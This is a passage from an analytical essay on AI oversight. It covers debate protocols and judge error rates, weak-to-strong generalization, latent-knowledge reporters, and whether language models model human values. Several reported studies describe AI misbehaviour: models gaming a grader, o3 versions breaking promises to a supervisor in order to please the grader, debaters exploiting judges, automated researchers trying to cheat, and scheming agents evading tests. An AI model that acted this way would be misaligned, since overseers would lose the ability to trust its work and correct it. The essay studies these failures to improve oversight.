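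If people get 100 of 10,000 equally common questions wrong, their error rate is 1%, as assumed. But if the debaters have learned to end every debate on one of those 100 questions, the judge is wrong every time, even though the assumption is still true of the natural distribution. The effect of Bob's power to overwrite then depends on which distribution sets his limit.

| Rule | Wrong answers Bob can overwrite | Result |
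|---|---|---|
| No overwriting | None of the 100 | Alice can win with false claims |
| Bob may overwrite 1% of the questions in debates | 1 of the 100 | Alice can still win with nearly all of them |
| Bob may overwrite 1% of natural questions | All 100 | Alice can't win with false claims, or with true ones that depend on these questions |

In the second row, the 1% assumption is false for the questions that arise in debates. In the third row, the assumption holds and the protocol is safe, but debates that end on these questions can no longer establish anything.

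Less extreme steering does less damage. If no question is more than k times as common in debates as in normal life, the judge's error rate in debates is at most k × ε, where ε is the judge's normal error rate. With ε at 1%, steering by a factor of ten could raise the error rate to 10%, and by a factor of 100, to 100%. Developers can always watch the trained debaters to see which questions debates produce. As Irving notes, they may not know the natural distribution, and either way the limit on human error remains an assumption.

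### How to set ε, and which claims survive

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about alignment, raised two objections in a comment on Irving's post. The first was that nobody can measure ε on many important questions, because there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that more resources will sometimes produce more accurate answers, for instance if a larger, more expert team takes more time. That would help developers estimate ε, provided they know μ, which he concedes is hard. For example, if a specialist team checked the judge's answers to 300 random questions from μ and found no mistakes, an error rate of 1% or more would be unlikely, because a judge that errs 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly.

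Irving's other suggestion was for developers to raise ε until debates stopped making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It gives Bob as much power as the task allows, but provides no evidence that people's error rate is below the chosen ε.

Wei Dai also asked which claims could survive the loss of an ε fraction of answers, and offered a pessimistic analogy. In it, the person is replaced with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Alice wants to show that one particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob can overwrite all of them, and Alice will lose unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply didn't address this.

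The analogy is less damaging for claims that rest on many common questions. Suppose μ covers routine inspections of a company's programs, with one question for each program, and 95% of the programs pass. Alice can still establish that at least 90% pass, since Bob can change only 1% of the answers. But she can't establish that a particular program passes if Bob overwrites its answer. An AI company would want to know about particular programs, so this restriction could be severe.

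### How people check an AI's answer

A limit on the judge's error would have to hold for people who have already seen the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how well people in that position check an answer. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%. Finally, they spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

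Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer the AI gave. On average, research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". The guidance was also poor. On questions GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the guidance's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

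An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to debate. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read one AI-written argument for each side. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, compared with 75% for the AI alone. In the extended 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both arguments helped when the AI was wrong, but this analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a fresh test. They also examined 72 conversations in which people rejected the AI's wrong answer. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. People would have fewer chances to do this with a more capable AI that lied consistently.

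These results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions, they found that people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6 on average). This fits the possibility that people answered what they knew and trusted the model on everything else, a strategy that provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods and that their results are little evidence about full debates.

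### Debates with human and AI judges

Full debates have produced more encouraging results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, with three short turns each. Judges picked one of two statements before the debate and again afterwards.

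| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

The improvement for individual people, from 38 to 53 out of 92, was statistically significant. But they started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with a sample this small, the final percentage has a margin of error of about ten points. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, unlike the fall for Gemma. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and AI judges probably already knew many of these facts.

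*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Their judgements were 4 to 10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The gain was largest for people with mainstream views, at up to 15% on COVID-19, but sceptics who had begun with the wrong answer also improved by about 5%.

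However, consultancy is easy to beat. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, the experiments that favoured debate assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right only half the time. A real AI system that chooses its own answer may be right far more often, so debate has to improve on a judge who simply trusts it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had outperformed simple trust with human judges and a leading model.

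Voudouris recommends juries as a remedy for individual blind spots, but warns that they can amplify an error if the jurors share it. The group votes in Carro and colleagues' experiment support juries of people. Juries of AI models did worse, and increasing them from three to seven members did not reliably improve them. In discussions among copies of one model, jurors in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, although the difference in three-member juries could be due to chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 within juries made up of one model. By the formula for averaging scores, even an unlimited number of jurors with a correlation of 0.7 is equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Juries drawn from different model families also performed worse than they would have if their errors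 were independent.

### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in these experiments were ordinary language models following instructions. They hadn't been trained against the judge, so the results can't show how much trained debaters would steer it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this with maths problems, whose answers the researchers could check. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as judge and didn't change during training. A more capable model trained alone to earn the judge's approval soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real accuracy fell. When it trained against a critic that argued with its answers, the judge remained reliable, and the method closed 45% of the performance gap. This is the strongest evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge from systematic error, and nobody had to list the judge's errors beforehand.

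The same paper warns that without constraints on the debaters, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. Carro and colleagues cite another recent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in maths but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

The judge also needs a minimum level of ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate beat simpler methods on code and logic problems once the judge was above a threshold. Their 2026 paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability. Every method in that comparison became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger, so a limit on error that holds for today's debaters may not hold for stronger ones.

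### Whether the limit is easier to establish than a model

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, argued that safe oversight needs a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. If he is right, developers can't avoid the modelling problem.

Irving's protocol doesn't require developers to have such a theory. As with the panel of five reviewers, knowing the error rate wouldn't reveal which questions the judge gets wrong, so the reduction a critic would need fails here too. Bob, rather than the developers, needs to know where the judge goes wrong, and he can learn this through practice because catching Alice exploiting an error helps him win. The protocol's weakness is that a real Bob may overlook an error that Alice has found.

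Where specialists can settle questions by taking more time, measuring the limit is the easier task. They can audit a random sample of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, and repeat the audit whenever further training changes those questions. Supporting a limit as low as 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without a mistake. The audits must also distinguish between reasons for failure. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy could fall on harder questions because judges struggle to follow them, or because debaters on both sides have begun to argue dishonestly. They provide solutions to difficult problems, with the errors marked by specialists, so that researchers can check whether debaters identify real flaws or invent them.

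Developers can't directly measure the limit for questions that no available person can settle and whose answers a computer can't check as formal proofs. They would have to assume that people are about as reliable on these questions as on the ones specialists can check. That assumption is about how human error changes with difficulty and with exposure to a persuasive AI, so it is part of the modelling problem, even though it concerns a single number rather than a full account of human judgement.

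The experiments so far provide little basis for choosing that number. Individual judges in Carro and colleagues' study were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, but they were judging the main question directly. In the debates Irving has in mind, people answer only the much simpler questions at the end of a long chain of claims, and none of these experiments measured how often people get those wrong.

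## Learning from weak supervision and from AI evaluators

Unlike debate, weak supervision doesn't need a person who answers the final question correctly, because it relies on a capable model to do better than the flawed judgments it learns from. Developers could also ask AI helpers to split an evaluation into parts that people can check, or hand alignment research over to AI. Each of these plans would spare developers from working out how human judges go wrong.

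### Students that outperform their supervisors

It is hard to test how well people supervise a model on questions they can't answer, because nobody can score the results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for a task, then trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's predictions for new examples. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

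(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. Students did worst on the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap.

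Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has the knowledge these tasks require, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task to do. To encourage students to use that knowledge, they rewarded confident predictions even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

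### Mistakes that are easy to learn

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues would expect this result with unlimited training data. To do better than its supervisor, the student must avoid fitting the labels too closely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists what earlier theories assume: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, its training includes stronger or different constraints, or training stops before the student has absorbed the mistakes.

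Without correct answers, it is hard to know when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end, but Burns and colleagues could find that point only by checking against correct labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, briefly training a model on biased labels does not lead to the right answer even as the data grow without limit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor's accuracy, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, limit what the student can achieve.

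The method therefore depends on the supervisor's mistakes being harder for the student to learn than the intended task. This is a much weaker assumption about errors than a full error model. Random slips satisfy it because they have no pattern to learn. The mistakes of the reviewer who approves every program with the faulty folder check may not, because "approve programs that look like this" is a simple rule.

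Encouragingly, larger students in the experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that people may be easier to imitate than small models are, because future models will have learned from human writing what people tend to think and say. The pretraining data may also have contained human answers to similar questions, making the right answers unusually easy to bring out. To partly check this second concern, they had an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervise a model that had learned from images without labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that most research has assumed clean data, whereas real supervisors often have systematic biases.

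### An error model found by AI researchers

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better methods. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, using a small supervisor and a somewhat larger student. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The Claude copies reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

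One of their methods, with a PGR of 78%, explicitly estimates the supervisor's error rates, which can vary with features of each example, such as the supervisor's confidence. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 80% of the time when B is better, the chance that A is better falls to 47%. If those rates are 45% and 55%, the supervisor's choice is weak evidence, and the chance falls only to 66%. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels.

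This is a small version of the modelling problem, and nobody had to solve it by hand. But the method can correct the supervisor only where the strong model is more accurate, so errors they share will remain. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, using the supervisor's internal activations to learn when to trust its labels. An explicit error model isn't always necessary. Another of the AI researchers' methods reached 93% partly by favouring students whose verdict stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

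The search also used information that a real overseer wouldn't have. The AI researchers could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed their answer to one example at a time to find out its correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new tasks, the best method had a PGR of 94% on maths and 47% on code, while the second had 75% on maths and made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried training Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that estimates error rates, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's own opinions was too crude.

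### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

A capable model may contain the right answer and still learn to give the answer its evaluators would give. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people favour plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the swap, even though the video doesn't show it.

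Developers could add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that.

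| Case | Is the diamond there? | Evaluator's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it on camera | No | No | No | No |
| Training: someone clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Given 1,000 training cases of the first three kinds, both reporters answer every one correctly. They give different answers only in the last case, which the evaluator gets wrong. If evaluators also mislabel 20 of the training cases, the direct translator matches 980 of the labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

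The human simulator predicts every human mistake, so it would contain the model of human error needed to solve the modelling problem. This would not help the developers, because the reporter would use that model to reproduce the mistakes.

Better labels can exclude some reporters that simulate people. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool the evaluators, and then supply the correct label. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that the evaluator hasn't thought of. A reporter that imitates the evaluator will get the case wrong, but a reporter that simulates a person who carefully checks all hundred will get it right. This second reporter will fail only later, when the AI uses some fact about transistors that nobody knows.

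Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of one bad reporter that it might produce. They don't prove that training would produce that reporter, and they find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way for a network to answer. They show that the training data don't determine which reporter developers get. The outcome also depends on which reporter the training process favours, which is a question about neural networks rather than people.

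### Models that side with the grader

Some evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning, where a grader, usually an automatic one, scores a model's work. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader to tell these two kinds of model apart.

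Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles and memos according to which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

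| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader both times. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, because the invented documents always gave the leadership the reverse of the grader's preference. The preferences had to differ because, in earlier trials, models that learned only what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too.

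Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little. The trend was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. When the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

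The experiment shows that more reinforcement learning can make a model depend more on its beliefs about the grader, which is reason to doubt that training favours the intended behaviour by default. It doesn't show that training on human labels would produce a human simulator, because these models were choosing actions rather than answering questions about what they knew. The experiment also counts against the hidden-model argument in one respect, because Højmark and colleagues could detect the problem without any theory of what graders get wrong.

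### Hard questions with known answers

Developers can test generalisation directly by training a model on easy questions and then giving it hard ones whose answers they already know. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) did this with six benchmarks, each divided into ten levels of difficulty. Across models of several families and sizes, performance dropped significantly as the gap between the training and test levels grew. Good results one level above the training data are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well five levels above it.

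Such tests can also cover the kind of judgement that research requires. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, because their results are known but the model can't have memorised them. Another suggestion is to use tasks that are hard for a layperson to supervise but easy for an expert.

A developer who runs these tests gets evidence without needing a theory of human error. If a reporter identifies fakes that fooled ordinary evaluators, it isn't simply simulating those evaluators, but it could still be simulating the specialists who planted the fakes. To rule that out, the developer would need a case that fools the specialists and some other way of finding out what happened.

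### Helpers that divide up an evaluation

If people can't judge a whole piece of work, they may still be able to judge its parts. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends reward models to more complex tasks. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes how people train a first agent with their own feedback, then use it to help them evaluate a second agent on harder tasks, use the second to help with a third, and so on. When people evaluate a very long program, for example, one helper might find every place where the program opens a file, while another tests those places with awkward file names.

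Splitting up a task helps only if people judge the parts much more reliably than the whole. Suppose someone judging a program directly is right 70% of the time. The helpers divide the evaluation into ten questions, and any wrong answer makes the verdict wrong. If the person's errors are independent and each answer is 98% reliable, all ten are right 82% of the time. If each answer is 95% reliable, that falls to 60%. Splitting the evaluation beats judging the program directly only when each answer is more than about 96.5% reliable.

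Experiments suggest that dividing a task into subtasks can reduce people's over-reliance on an AI model but make them less accurate when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested kinds of help on 122 questions about which a model was unsure. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. People who answered smaller subtasks without seeing the model's answers showed no such sign of over-reliance. But when the model was right, they scored 25 points lower than people who saw the two answers, which puts them roughly 8 points below people with no help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where raters checked facts, most kinds of help improved accuracy when the AI was right, but debate and bare search results did not do so significantly.

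Imperfect AI assistance can still improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers of cases in which a court may rule for one side because the other never responded. Reviewers accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost to its errors. Reviewers with AI assistance generally did better than either the AI alone or unaided reviewers. A method that promises only this kind of improvement doesn't need to solve the problem of modelling human values and errors.

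Christiano and colleagues raise a problem for a more ambitious promise, one that remains even if every helper is honest and competent. Training a network to predict something may take far less computation than training helpers to explain everything the network has learned. If so, developers could have enough computation to train a powerful predictor but not the helpers needed to make it understandable, and an AI system could still exploit facts that no helper they can train is able to explain.

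### Ten studies and one assumption

AI systems could also do the research needed to align their successors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence about whether the next is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. People, and increasingly the agents themselves, would combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

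Many tasks in alignment research lack clear criteria for success. Researchers can check whether code runs, but not whether a laboratory test of honesty predicts honesty in use. Human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. Later experiments exposed that error, but in alignment, researchers may discover an error only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

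AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Even sound studies can mislead when people combine them. The paper imagines ten studies that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming. Each study finds nothing suspicious 90% of the time if the agent isn't scheming, and 45% of the time if it is. Each clean result therefore halves the odds of scheming, and ten reduce them to 1 to 1,024 if the results are independent.

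Now suppose all the studies assume that a scheming agent behaves the same in tests as in use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, and if so, a scheming agent passes every study as easily as an honest one would. After n clean results, the odds of scheming are

0.8 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.2

| Clean studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
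|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Effectively zero | 17% |

Someone who overlooks the shared assumption will estimate the risk at 0.1% instead of 17%, even though no study contains a mistake. As with averaging correlated scores, adding more studies of the same kind barely lowers the risk. One study that tested the assumption and reduced the doubt about it from 20% to 2% would lower the risk to about 2%.

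The 20% figure doesn't appear in any of the ten results, so someone has to estimate it. Agents that share training data, and human reviewers with similar backgrounds, may all fail to notice that an estimate is needed. This supports the hidden-model argument, because trusting the combined verdict requires some account of what the agents and reviewers tend to overlook.

### Letting an agent choose the evidence

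One way to simplify the problem is to have an agent select a few key papers for people to read. Selecting three studies out of thirty, for example, reduces the number of pairs whose assumptions might overlap from 435 to three. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. If three of the thirty studies contain worrying results and the agent considers them unimportant, people will read three reassuring papers and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

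The exchange may still be worthwhile if the agent's choice is easier to check than the full body of evidence. For example, people could read five of the 27 rejected papers at random, for a 47% chance of finding at least one of the three worrying ones. They could also compare the choices of agents with different training, although those agents might share a blind spot too.

The same paper suggests a different kind of summary, in which an agent produces a few new studies designed to capture what the whole collection has established. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the collection's conclusions from them. People would have less to read, and the scoring could expose a summary that leaves out important results. It would not reveal a false assumption shared across the collection, because a faithful summary would repeat it.

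### Automated research on problems with a score

These objections are weaker where a benchmark, rather than a person's opinion, determines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks for each problem, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of benchmarks seems to matter.

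The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers proposed ideas for. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

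The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, though none of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to research without clear measures of success.

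Automated research can save a great deal of human work on a problem with good benchmarks, without a general theory of human error. Somebody still has to decide what to measure and whether the measure reflects what matters in use. Anthropic expects evaluating research to become the main bottleneck as AI makes ideas easy to generate. It hopes better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train automated researchers to evaluate tasks that have no clear score. Those methods would have to generalise correctly to tasks where nobody can calculate a PGR.

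## Whether pretrained language models already supply the missing model

Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model having already learned most of what it needs. This suggests a general reply to the hidden-model argument, which is that the modelling problem does return in one method after another but is now much smaller. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about people's wishes, choices and mistakes. If they have learned from it how human behaviour relates to human values, then a method that leaves this question to a language model has reduced a hard problem to one that is mostly solved.

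The reply has four premises.

1. Aligning an AI system takes an account of what people value and of how their words and actions depart from it.
2. Pretraining on human text gives a language model such an account.
3. Developers can obtain the account by asking the model questions.
4. An AI system built on the answers will act on them.

Critics who use the hidden-model argument already accept the first premise, so the dispute is about the other three.

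### Knowing, telling and acting

Matthew Barnett defended the second and third premises in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post about the views of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These researchers had described the problem of value identification, which is how to specify a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from bad ones. In Yudkowsky's illustration, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building. The wish leaves out most of what the person cares about, and a genie grants it by throwing the mother out of the building.

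Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to supplying the missing function because it usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say, and when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it answers nearly as well as an average person. He says this takes more than understanding human values, since a system that understands them might lie or stay silent. He also distinguishes it from caring about those values, which he doesn't claim GPT-4 does.

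Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thought the hard part was getting something into a system's preferences rather than into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise, and that his point was about a function people can consult.

Much of the discussion was about who had believed what, but some was about how useful such a function would be. One commenter summed up Barnett's position as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Another objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger lacks context and thinks more slowly than the AI system, whereas a language model inside the system could use all of the system's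 information. Even with that speed and context, the system would still need a reason to follow the advice.

Another comment reframed the question as how complicated a goal is for a system that already has a detailed model of the world. If the system has a thousand concepts that could serve as its goal, picking one takes only about ten bits, far fewer than describing human values from scratch. But "what this person wants", "what this person says they want" and "what most people think this person wants" may all be among the thousand. They are about equally easy to specify, so a preference for simple goals won't reliably select the first.

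### How well models predict people

There is strong evidence that language models can predict how people respond on average. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated how participants would respond to each version of the material, and the simulated differences between versions correlated strongly with the real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results.

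However, the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that GPT-4 estimated the effects to be about twice their real size. One cause of such exaggeration is that simulated people's answers vary too little. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the spread of answers within a group. If a message raises support by 0.5 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2, the effect is 0.25. If a model predicts the same 0.5-point rise but a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect is 1.

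In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in leading general-purpose models. On 25 effects from held-out studies, these models' average errors ranged from 1.25 to 3.9. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. Their own model, Chiron, trained on human responses and on published averages and spreads, had an average error of 0.22. They also gave models part of a person's record and asked them to predict withheld answers in 29 areas of behaviour. Chiron was right about 50% of the time, and the general-purpose models 39 to 42%.

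*BehaviorBench*, a set of tests by Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), showed a similar pattern across 20 models. General-purpose models predicted averages better than models trained on behavioural data, but understated how much people differ. In *SimBench* (2025), 10 of the 45 models predicted the distribution of people's answers less accurately than a guess that every answer is equally common.

Too little variety is a serious fault in an error model. In the Moral Machine study, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models lean the same way as people on average but give almost deterministic answers where people are divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer one option and a model picks it 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula would give a reward gap of 0.41 for the people and 2.94 for the model,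 making a slight preference look about seven times stronger.

Prediction is also harder over long stretches of real life. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), human annotators made better predictions than models given the same records of what people did over time and across different settings. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed poorly.

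### Small changes in wording

Moral judgements look like an especially easy case, because in earlier work GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these actions and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

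| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its key | −0.5 | 3.7 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | −2.4 | −3.5 |
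| Closed the elevator door on an elderly mosquito | 1.2 | −3.3 |

The models' correlations with people were 0.97–0.99 on the original wording but fell to 0.46–0.64 on the new wording. People disagreed more about the new versions, but each had nearly 200 raters, so the disagreement can't explain the size of the drop.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text rather than of meaning. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the models differed considerably. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4, and those of two Llama-based models by about 1.2. All four models tested are now old, and current models might well handle the rewording better. Testing with reworded examples is still a good method, because a high correlation on familiar examples would have hidden the problem.

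Newer evidence suggests that the difficulty is now with borderline cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect on whom models blamed, but their verdicts changed when the story was told from another person's point of view or when they were asked to explain their verdict before giving it instead of after. Most of the changes were in borderline cases, where a developer would most want advice.

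### The same choices from different causes

Even perfect prediction would not establish the second premise because, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone doesn't show which choices were mistakes.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, provide an example of how similar choices can hide different causes. They use a theory in which a shopper picks the fancier of two jars of jam if

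quality weight × extra quality > price weight × extra price

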